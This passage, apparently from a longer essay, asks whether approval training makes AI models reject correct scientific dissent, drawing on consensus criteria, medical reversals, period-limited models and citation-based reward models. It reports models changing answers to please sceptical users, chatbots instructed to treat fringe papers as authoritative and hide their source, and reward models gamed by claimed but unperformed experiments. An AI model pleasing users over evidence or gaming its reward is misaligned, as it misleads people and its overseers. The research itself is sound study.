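Approval training works well when the experts are right, so it matters how often they are. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) offers a 95% criterion for identifying claims on which experts are safe to trust. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. He argues that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met both conditions. His examples of such claims include the evolution of humans from fish and the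 spiral shape of the Milky Way.

The three vindicated dissenters are not obvious counterexamples. Branch (2024), reviewing Peter Vickers's *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, reports that Vickers concluded the belief in fixed continents met neither the 95% condition nor the diversity condition. Nobody polled obstetricians in 1850 or gastroenterologists in 1980, so we can't be sure about the other two cases. Even the consensus on HIV is hard to measure exactly. More than 5,000 scientists and physicians signed a declaration in 2000 that HIV causes AIDS, but signatures don't show how many people declined to sign.

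Branch's best objection is to Vickers's diversity condition. Nineteenth-century physicists were extremely confident in classical physics, which later turned out to be wrong in important ways. Vickers excludes this case because about 99% of those physicists were men, and admits that this may look like a "cheap" way out. Branch replies that the condition is about diverse perspectives, which Vickers never defines. If Vickers can always find some kind of diversity that a mistaken community lacked, no mistake will count against the criterion.

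In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, the philosopher Mario Alai asks why the criterion should work. His main worry is that scientists may agree because they follow each other. Vickers answers that science rewards criticism, so more than 5% of specialists should share any reasonable doubt. But he grants that the pressure to conform may be stronger today than in the 1960s, and in the end he relies on the historical record.

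It is hard to estimate a failure rate from that record. Alai counts 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that Vickers says met the criterion long ago, all of which have survived. Vickers chose them as good examples, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, because at a rate of 9.5% there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures among 30. His case therefore depends more on the lack of a convincing counterexample than on these successes.

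A claim can also be partly true. Alai's example is "all swans are white", which is false because of Australia's black swans but works well in Europe. He suggests that a 95% consensus guarantees only that some part of the claim will last.

Even if Vickers is right, ordinary approval training would make his criterion hard to use. Suppose 70% of raters support one claim and 95% support another, and the model is initially equally likely to support or reject each. After training at $\beta = 0.1$, it rejects the first claim once in about 4,800 answers and the second once in six trillion. A person who asks about each claim a few times would get only supportive answers for both, although only the second meets the 95% threshold.

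### Medical practices that failed their trials

Experts seem much less reliable if we look at what doctors do instead of what scientists call facts. Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 146 (40%) of the 363 articles that tested an established medical practice, the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive.

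The 40% figure comes only from practices that were tested, and it can't be applied to all of medicine because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Nobody knows how many established practices there were. If there were 3,000, each of the 363 articles tested a different one, and all the untested ones were sound, the failure rate would be about 5%. But the untested practices could also include many undiscovered failures.

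Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, examined just over 3,000 trials, so the reversals make up about 13% of the total. This is much lower than 40% mainly because the total includes trials of new treatments. Prasad and colleagues' 146 reversals are likewise only 11% of the 1,344 articles they found about medical practices of any kind, new or established.

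These counts don't contradict Vickers, because doctors can adopt a treatment widely without 95% of them calling its benefit a fact. They also don't measure how often dissenters are right. A trial can overturn a practice that nobody had challenged publicly, and neither study counted the challengers whose ideas failed.

### A 34% chance

Suppose that 1 in 100 serious challenges to a consensus is right. A new challenge arrives with evidence that is 50 times as likely to appear if the challenger is right as if the experts are. The starting odds are 1 to 99, so

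$$\frac{1}{99}\times 50=\frac{50}{99}, \qquad \frac{50}{50+99}\approx 0.34$$

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 challenges, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. If all of the right ones produce such evidence, then so do one in 50 of the wrong ones, which is 198. That makes 298 challenges with such evidence, of which 100 are right.

An honest agent that had to choose would side with the experts, who still have a 66% chance of being right, and so would an approval-trained agent. But suppose a decisive experiment costs $1 million, and a correct challenge is worth $100 million if the experiment confirms it. The expected benefit is then about $34 million, so the experiment is well worth funding even though it will probably show that the experts are right.

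The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and neither Vickers's historical cases nor the medical trials give the true one. The next table shows how much the figure matters when the evidence and the experiment stay the same.

| Share of serious challenges that are right | Chance that this challenger is right | Expected gain from the experiment, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $3.8 million |
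| 1 in 100 | 34% | $32.6 million |
| 1 in 20 | 72% | $71.5 million |

The best verdict changes between the second and third rows, but the experiment is worthwhile in all three. An agent can therefore know what to investigate even when it is very unsure how often dissenters are right.

Real experiments are rarely decisive. Suppose this one would support the challenger 90% of the time if the challenger is right and 5% of the time otherwise. A positive result would then raise the probability that the challenger is right from 34% to 90%, and a negative result would lower it to 5%. The experiment would still be very informative for $1 million.

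Some challenges aren't worth testing. If only 1 in 1,000 challenges is right and a challenger has no evidence, the expected benefit is $100,000, which doesn't justify spending $1 million. The case for testing also doesn't excuse Mbeki's policy. By 2000 the evidence strongly favoured the experts, and withholding treatment from a whole country put lives at risk and wasn't a proper experiment.

### How language models respond to sceptics and fringe science

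Language models might abandon even a well-founded consensus if they learn to please whoever is talking to them. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about established facts, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept the content of each question the same but varied the user's attitude from neutral to concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. (The paper gives a total of 135,000 responses, though its own breakdown multiplies out to 202,500.)

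An AI judge gave nearly all the climate answers high marks for following the consensus, whatever the user's attitude. Cheon therefore also measured how often the models used phrases that assert the consensus. On this second measure, Llama's score for climate change almost tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strong sceptic. Qwen's rose by 0.054, and Mistral's hardly changed. A concerned user had almost no effect on any of the models, so they were not simply reacting to any expression of feeling.

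Llama's firmness is questionable, because a user's doubt is not evidence about the climate in either direction. An honest model might explain more to a sceptic, but it should not become more certain. Llama's behaviour also varied by topic. With a strong sceptic, its score rose by 0.133 on climate myths but fell by 0.050 on vaccine myths.

In longer conversations, with five turns of increasing scepticism about climate change, Llama became less assertive about facts (by 0.38 points) but more assertive in correcting myths (by 0.50). These results come from only a few questions, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

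Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stayed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the scepticism. The study did not compare the models before and after approval training, so it can't show whether that training caused any of this behaviour.

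In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) changed the model's sources instead of the user's attitude. Using ChatGPT 5.1, they gave one custom chatbot ten papers on gravitational waves and another chatbot ten papers on the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The papers came from viXra, an online archive of mostly unorthodox science. They told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics and not to reveal their source.

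Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version 1.4. The altered version's answers described the detected signals as real, but not as ripples in spacetime. The other chatbot gave a confident derivation of the fine-structure constant from sphere packing and the golden ratio. The team's non-physicists could not have spotted the errors without help.

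This shows how easily someone can replace the authority that a model follows. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had to retrain a model. The result doesn't show that fringe papers can persuade a language model, because the models were following their instructions.

Ordinary ChatGPT's good marks also don't prove that it weighed the evidence. Collins and colleagues suggest that language models usually agree with mainstream science because it dominates their training text on technical subjects. In a separate trial, the team asked several models to write up an invented discovery involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. None noticed that the detector could not have picked up the supposed signal.

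## Language models trained only on old texts

If language models agree with mainstream science mainly because it fills their training text, a model trained on the books of an earlier century should repeat that century's mistakes. Felin and Holweg (2024) make this case in *Theory Is All You Need* by imagining a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, and asking how it would respond to his claim that the Earth moves around the Sun.

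Felin and Holweg argue that a language model learns only which words tend to go together. Nearly all the astronomy available in 1633 put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's work was a small and largely banned exception. They say a model trained on those texts would follow the majority and call Galileo's view delusional. It couldn't run experiments, so it would have no other way to find the truth. It also couldn't tell a correct minority view from a wrong one. The astronomer Tycho Brahe published popular claims about astrology, and they think the model would have been far more likely to endorse those than Galileo's view.

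### Do a model's answers follow the majority?

The argument depends on the step from how often a claim appears in the text to how often the model makes it. For a claim with no connection to anything else, the step is sound. Suppose a share $q$ of the texts that answer a question side with Galileo, and the model gives his answer with probability $p$. Training on text reduces the average penalty

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

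which is smallest when $p=q$. If 2% of the texts side with Galileo, so will 2% of the model's answers.

Approval training suppresses minority views much more strongly. If 2% of raters also preferred Galileo's answer, the model would give it about once in four quintillion answers, according to the formula for the trained optimum with $\beta = 0.1$.

But scientific claims are rarely isolated, and a model can predict many texts at once by learning a rule that connects them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes a test of whether this favours the truth. The researchers trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions, in fixed proportions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) preferred the correct solutions 59.0% of the time. Models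 with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. The larger model probably preferred correct solutions because they all follow the same rules, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one.

The researchers compared the right answer with all the wrong ones together, so the 59.0% doesn't result from wrong answers being split among several alternatives. If half the texts give the right answer and the other half split evenly among five wrong ones, a model that merely copies these frequencies will prefer the right answer to any single wrong one by 50% to 10%.

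This result weakens the claim that a language model can only count mentions, but it gives little reason to think a model would have sided with Galileo. Ptolemy's astronomy was a system of rules rather than a collection of random errors, and it predicted the planets' positions well, so a model could have learned it as a rule too.

A model's answer also depends on what the user shows it. When Collins and colleagues gave chatbots fringe physics papers and told them to follow those papers over the mainstream, the chatbots did. A user could likewise have told the model of 1633 that Galileo had seen Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system can't produce. But Brahe's system produces them while keeping the Earth still, so a model that weighed this evidence well might still have sided against Galileo.

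Felin and Holweg limit their claims to AI as it was in 2024, and allow that later systems might reason more as people do.

### Known answers and new questions

Thomas Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, puts more of the blame on what developers reward. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was excellent at school because he could predict what the examiners wanted, but he found research very hard because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are making the same kind of student when they train and test models on difficult questions with known answers. He calls the result "yes-men on servers" and contrasts it with Copernicus, who proposed his theory "despite all his training dataset". Fortune (2025) reports that he also uses the game of Go as a comparison, saying that mastering it is impressive but inventing it is the bigger challenge.

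Wolf is right that the reward matters, but so does the source of the known answers. Obstetricians would have written the answer key for an obstetrics examination in 1850, and a student who agreed with Semmelweis would have lost marks. The answer to a mathematics problem can come from a computer-checked proof, and a student can't earn those marks by agreeing with anyone. Training on known answers doesn't teach a model to follow expert opinion unless the answers come from expert opinion.

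Wolf also wrote in the 2025 essay that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge. This is no longer true, since AI systems had produced verified solutions to open research questions by the end of that year, as Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump*. Wolf had expected impressive proofs, but he counted them as the work of a good student because somebody else had set the question.

### Rediscovering relativity

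Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he proposed this "Einstein Test" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*, he thought the systems available at the time "clearly would not be capable" of passing.

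Five researchers published a more detailed Einstein Test in May 2026. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough that the system has not seen, and give the system the knowledge available before that breakthrough. The experts would then act as research assistants, providing the result of any measurement the system asked for that was possible at the time. The system would pass if its solution was formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The researchers did not specify how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce, or how much time it would get.

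The research assistants would also be a useful addition to the historical test, because they could give an agent the results of its inquiries. An agent studying childbed fever could ask about the women who gave birth in the street, and one studying ulcers in 1954 could ask for a silver stain.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models would fail to discover general relativity for reasons unrelated to approval. He thinks they are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but can't do abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising).

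Zahavy points out that Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to learn from. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have improved little by replacing the theory. Einstein started instead by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would not feel gravity. Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly have derived the rest of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks AI would need to try things out in a simulated physical world to find those assumptions.

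General relativity is an unusually hard example, however, because there was no discrepancy to explain as large as the gap between the two Vienna clinics' death rates. Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is also late for testing Zahavy's argument. Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, the leap Zahavy considers hardest, in 1907, so a complete library from 1911 would contain it.

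### Keeping later knowledge out

These tests need a model that wasn't trained on texts revealing the outcome, and instructing a modern model to ignore the outcome doesn't work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of a 20-billion-parameter model on descriptions of five scientific episodes, three real and two constructed. The model had to identify which of two explanations was a reinterpretation. Its accuracy was 87% when the descriptions included the real names and terms and 48% when these were replaced, compared with 50% for guessing.

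One of the episodes was Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals, which the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling dismissed as ordinary crystals grown together. The model chose correctly in all twelve attempts with the names and in half of the attempts without them. Relativity was the only episode in which its accuracy held up after the renaming, because the model could recognise the algebra. Each episode had only twelve attempts, but the overall difference is large.

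Having a modern model imitate old prose doesn't solve the problem either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period writing did not make its output consistent with the period's style. After further training on such writing, the model's output fooled an automated judge, but people could still tell the difference. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that researchers may have to train the model on old text from the start.

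Several groups have built period-limited models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced one called TypewriterLM and compared it with others. They asked each model about historical events from before its cutoff, and counted an answer only if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. They also tested the models on difficult multiple-choice school science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

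| Model | Training text | Parameters | Events recalled | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | English, to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | English, to 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6% of the science questions right. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has a suitable cutoff for rediscovering relativity, but it did no better than guessing. If it failed to find the theory, that would be weak evidence that old texts keep a model from moving past old beliefs. Talkie is the most capable of the four, but it can't be used for Hassabis's test because general relativity was 15 years old at its cutoff.

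In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a language model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They suggest testing it on later inventions such as Sikorsky's helicopter, but the tests they report are more modest. In one, they measured how well the model predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

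In the other test, models trained only on old texts read a few example computer programs and then tried to write new ones, but solved only very simple problems. One model saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The achievement is tiny, but no text from before 1931 contained the answer, so the model wasn't repeating a majority opinion.

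The builders have not kept out all later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used a program to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, yet Talkie still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM's corpus of 54 billion tokens included the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to library records that date a series by the year it began, so volumes printed decades later are dated too early. A geology journal founded in the 1890s could introduce plate tectonics in the same way.

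Even without leaks, a period-limited model is an imperfect guide to its period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at judging which answers were likely, but commercial models were better at writing answers. No model represented the past fully persuasively.

### Old texts with modern raters

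The Einstein tests and the period-limited models vary the text a model is trained on, and the tests then measure whether it can make a discovery. Neither shows how a reward from contemporary raters affects a model's treatment of someone else's discovery. Semmelweis had already introduced hand washing by 1849, so an agent of that year needed only to judge his evidence. A system that judged it perfectly would get no credit in an Einstein test.

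Talkie did receive something like approval training, but from a rater in 2026. To turn it into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first trained it on question-and-answer pairs taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it to produce the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Although Talkie's knowledge was from before 1931, an earlier version picked up the modern rater's style from this training and answered in "listicles".

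GPT-1900 has a similar weakness, because it learned to converse from answers that modern models had written freely. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this with TypewriterLM by building its example answers from the words of pre-1913 documents. A program rejected any answer that used other words, apart from a short list of common function words. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. But a modern AI judge still helped choose which examples to keep, based on their quality, so a present-day rater affected what the model learned.

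Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use period-limited models as the judges. That would come closer to using a panel of experts from the period, but a model trained on all sorts of text from 1930 is not equivalent to a panel of that year's geologists. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that talking to a period-limited model doesn't establish what people of the period believed. They instead used Talkie to study living people, in a randomised experiment with 240 participants. A conversation and guessing game with Talkie reduced participants' tendency to think of the past as more moral than the present, compared with the same activities with GPT-5.5.

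### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tuned a period-limited model on the judgments of that period's experts and then shown it a correct dissenter's evidence. To do this for Vienna, researchers would need a capable model whose training text ended in November 1847, just before Hebra's notice. They would collect expert judgments from the medical reviews, textbooks and meeting minutes of the 1840s and turn them into comparisons, such as one in which an answer recommending a treatment a reviewer praised is ranked above an answer recommending one he dismissed. A reward model trained on these comparisons would stand in for the panel.

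The comparisons should leave out the dispute over Semmelweis. If they included it, the reward would directly reflect the panel's hostility, and the formula already predicts the outcome. Without it, the experiment would test whether an agent that has learned to please obstetricians on other questions also rejects a new claim they would dislike. The researchers could then add the ratings of Semmelweis and measure how much further the answers moved.

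Researchers would need two copies of the model, one trained on the panel's approval and the other trained only to answer questions clearly, as TypewriterLM was. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a period-limited one only in its training cutoff, so comparing an old model with a modern one mixes several differences. The two copies would have the same training text and size and, as far as possible, differ only in the reward.

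The researchers would then show both copies a table of the two clinics' death rates before and after the washing began, and ask each for a verdict, advice and an inquiry. A second version of the table would show equal death rates at the two clinics throughout. A copy that answered both versions alike would not be using the evidence. The researchers should also include a dissenting claim that turned out to be wrong, to test whether the approval-trained copy is better at rejecting bad ideas or just rejects unpopular ones.

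If 30 of the first copy's 100 answers supported Semmelweis and 10 of the approval-trained copy's 100 did, the test used for the Vienna death rates would give $z = 3.5$, so the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. But that result would cover only one pair of models, so the researchers would have to repeat the training several times. They could also compare each copy's answers with the probabilities it assigns in multiple-choice questions, as Liang and colleagues did with shopping assistants. This might reveal a copy whose probabilities favor the washing being effective but whose answers to the user contradict that.

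The Vienna version would be hard to build. Most of the argument took place in German, while TypewriterLM and Talkie learned almost entirely from English. An English model's answers might match the view of the London doctors, who already believed that hands could carry the fever. The model would also have to be far better at science than TimeCapsuleLLM, the only one in the table with a cutoff before 1900.

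For ulcers, the researchers could train a model only on text written through the end of 1982, then show it Marshall and Warren's results from their 100 patients. Training on modern medical writing would make the model much more capable, but most of the text is still under copyright. Luo and colleagues mention models with cutoffs up to 1963 and from 2000 onwards, but none for the early 1980s.

Continental drift is the most practical case at present. Talkie's text ends in December 1930, after the book of the New York symposium and before the articles by Willis and Schuchert that closed the American debate. The book's contributors could supply some of the ratings, and reviews in geology journals the rest. Talkie has picked up information about the United Nations, so researchers would first have to check that it has not picked up postwar geology too. They would also have to replace the conversational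 training that used Claude, because otherwise both copies would start with the preferences of a rater trained on geology that accepts continental drift.

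## AI trained to predict what scientists will value

Researchers would have to piece together a 1930 panel's opinions from old reviews, but today's scientists record their judgments in databases and will give more by email. Several groups have trained AI on these judgments, and some of these models already supply the reward for training other models. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CycleResearcher, in which one model imitates peer reviewers' scores and supplies the reward for another that writes papers.

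### Citations as a reward

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, base the training reward on citations instead of reviewers' judgments. They call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback because citations reflect the choices of a whole field. They define "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact.

The researchers started with 2.1 million preprints in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields, and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

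They then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to read the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and pick the more cited one. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, they gave the model each pair twice, once in each order, and it had to be right both times, so guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the results for the version with 30 billion parameters.

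| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the same period as the training papers | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 611 pairs of conference papers, ranked by reviewers' scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 160 pairs of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The 2025 papers are the most useful test, because a language model's training data may include discussion of older papers that became famous. The training pairs ended in 2024, and accuracy was still 81.4% on papers from the last four months of 2025, which came out after the underlying model was released. But GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, so much of this skill doesn't require it.

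The test on reviewers' scores is easier than it looks. Tong and colleagues dropped the half of the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of the rest. A correct dissenter's paper would probably have divided the reviewers, so this test provides little evidence of how the judge would treat such a paper.

### A tournament of ideas

A second model, Scientific Thinker, learns to propose ideas. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract. Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for idea $o_i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

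$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of ideas, and $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers $o_i$ to $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. The average reward is always 0.5, and training makes ideas that score above the average more likely.

Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those of the untrained version, and a majority chose the trained model's in 81.5% of cases. For ideas based on papers from after the training period, the figure was 83.0%. But when Tong and colleagues trained the model with a judge that had not learned from citations, the figures were still 73.0% and 70.5%. So most of the gain over 50% came from training on a language model's judgments and did not depend on the citation data.

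No scientist rated these ideas, and nobody carried them out. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful about using AI raters in place of scientists. In *TIGER*, they had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings ordered pairs of ideas the same way as the other researcher about 75% of the time. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched one researcher 54% of the time and the other 46%, which is about chance. Two people are a tiny sample, but the AI ratings clearly didn't reflect their preferences.

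Gu and colleagues also warn that a model can earn a high reward by claiming to have done experiments it hasn't. They have another model rewrite each idea neutrally before scoring it, and they subtract points for unsupported claims. Scientific Thinker could have the same problem, since its judge learned from the abstracts of finished papers.

### Asking the authors

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and invited the preprints' authors to judge AI-generated ideas based on their own papers.

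A language model first extracted each paper's central puzzle, background facts and hypothesis. In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers repay more reliably when a group is liable for each member's loan, and the hypothesis is that the members monitor and pressure each other. Bao and colleagues gave 26 language models the puzzle and background, but not the hypothesis, and asked them for hypotheses. The researchers discarded cases in which the puzzle or background revealed the paper's hypothesis.

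Each author received the five most distinct AI ideas for their paper. They rated each idea from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to adopt it. About 6% of those invited took part, supplying 25,139 sets of ratings. Their age, output, citations and past use of AI were similar to those of the scientists who didn't respond.

Probability mattered most to the scientists. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher on average, compared with 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses.

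This could put dissenting ideas at a disadvantage. Suppose a gastroenterologist in 1983 had rated the bacterial theory of ulcers 8 for novelty and 2 for probability, and a new version of the acid theory 3 for novelty and 7 for probability. If everything else was equal, the bacterial theory would score 0.6 points higher for novelty but 1.6 lower for probability, leaving it about a point behind.

Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. They write in their abstract that no model proposes these spontaneously. Their detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that humans rarely proposed them and every model did so even less often. The researchers blame the training text, because scientists publish far more positive findings than null ones.

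This gap would not have stopped a model from proposing the ideas of Semmelweis, Wegener or Marshall, since all three made positive claims. It matters more for medical reversals like those Prasad and colleagues counted, many of which begin with somebody asking whether an established treatment does anything. Null claims may also be getting rarer in the scientific literature. In medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with at least one null claim had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, though the timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

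### A model of scientists' opinions

Bao and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model that predicts which of two ideas a scientist will rate higher. For biologists' ratings, it was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The best general-purpose reward models did little better than chance. As a rough comparison, two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

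The "probability" this model predicts is a scientist's opinion, so a version trained on gastroenterologists in 1983 would have given the bacterial theory a low score. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can capture scientists' current taste, but that it is harder to capture how they revise it.

Separate scores could still help with the inquiry part of the historical test. A developer could reward proposed experiments for being novel and feasible, and ignore whether scientists expect them to succeed. The silver stain of Palmer's samples might have scored well. But a test of a worthless theory can also be novel and feasible, so the developer would need some other way to decide which unlikely ideas deserve funding.

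### Early and late citations

A judge trained on citations wouldn't necessarily reject correct dissent, because scientists also cite work they disagree with. Most of the North American contributors to the 1928 book on continental drift opposed Wegener, but their references would have added to his citation count. (Duesberg's critics would have done the same for him.)

A neglected paper gets neither support nor criticism. Under Tong and colleagues' rules, a paper with fewer than 8 citations can appear in the training pairs only as the loser, because the winner must have at least 8 more citations than the loser. If the other paper also has few citations, the rules exclude the pair.

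Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it is expected to receive over all future years, but in practice they have to use the citations it has so far. They counted citations of the 2025 papers on 22 July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after publication. The next table uses invented numbers for two papers from the same month to show how misleading such an early count could be.

| | Citations after 18 months | Citations after 20 years |
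|---|---|---|
| A paper that extends the consensus | 40 | 90 |
| A paper with a correct dissenting claim | 4 | 600 |

The first paper is labeled better at 18 months, but the other is labeled better at 20 years. Both gaps pass even the stricter filter that Tong and colleagues used for their main test. A judge that predicted the dissenter's success would lose a point under the early label, and training would make it less likely to give that answer again.

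The training data mix early and late labels, since a paper from 2011 had about 14 years to attract citations and one from late 2024 had only about a year. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers, which citation researchers call "sleeping beauties", become influential late, and they suggest modelling how citations change over time. *Forsaking your own* (2025) traces the study of delayed recognition to Eugene Garfield.

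Even a judge with perfect late labels could undervalue dissent. Suppose an unlikely idea has a 5% chance of collecting 2,000 citations and will otherwise get 5, while a safe idea will certainly get 60. The expected number for the unlikely idea is

$$0.05\times 2000+0.95\times 5=104.75$$

The unlikely idea has the greater potential impact by Tong and colleagues' definition. But it would win only 5% of comparisons with the safe idea, and the judge gets its reward for picking the winner, whatever the margin, so the judge learns to choose the safe idea every time. If the other seven ideas in a tournament are all safe, the unlikely one gets a reward of zero, and Scientific Thinker learns not to propose it. This is bad for inquiry because an unlikely idea can be well worth testing.

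### Are surprising papers undervalued at first?

Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, looked for evidence in more than two million papers. They measured surprise with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. If the model gives the $N$ tokens of an abstract the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, each based on the tokens before it, then

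$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 9 means that the model was about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Zhang and Evans used only papers published after each model's training data ended. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores only modestly, which suggests that perplexity reflects more than unusual wording. These are the averages for one of the models, Llama-3-8B:

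| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| All original research articles | 9.15 |
| Papers that a panel of scientists called unsurprising | 9.14 |
| Papers that the panel called surprising | 13.20 |
| Papers cited in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |

Surprising papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Reviewers were less confident about them and, by some of the models' measures, disagreed more about their quality. But reviewers rated them very slightly higher on average, so they did not generally penalize surprise.

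In the natural and social sciences, early citations rose with perplexity up to a point and then fell sharply. In the top 5% of journals, more surprising papers also got fewer early citations, although the correlation was weak (about −0.12 or stronger, depending on the model). Using early citations as a training label would therefore tend to penalize the most surprising papers.

This doesn't show that those papers deserved better. Most of the sample was published after March 2023, too recently for Zhang and Evans to see whether the neglected papers caught up. The retracted papers were almost as surprising as the ones behind *Nature*'s list, so an agent rewarded for high perplexity would learn to produce nonsense as readily as discoveries. In the arts and humanities, surprising papers appeared in less prestigious journals and received fewer citations.

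Perplexity also predicted poorly what individual scientists find new. When Bao and colleagues tested a version of it, it was close to chance at predicting which of two AI ideas for the same paper the author would call more novel. It may work better for comparing published papers from a whole field than short answers to one question.

### Ratings before and after the experiment

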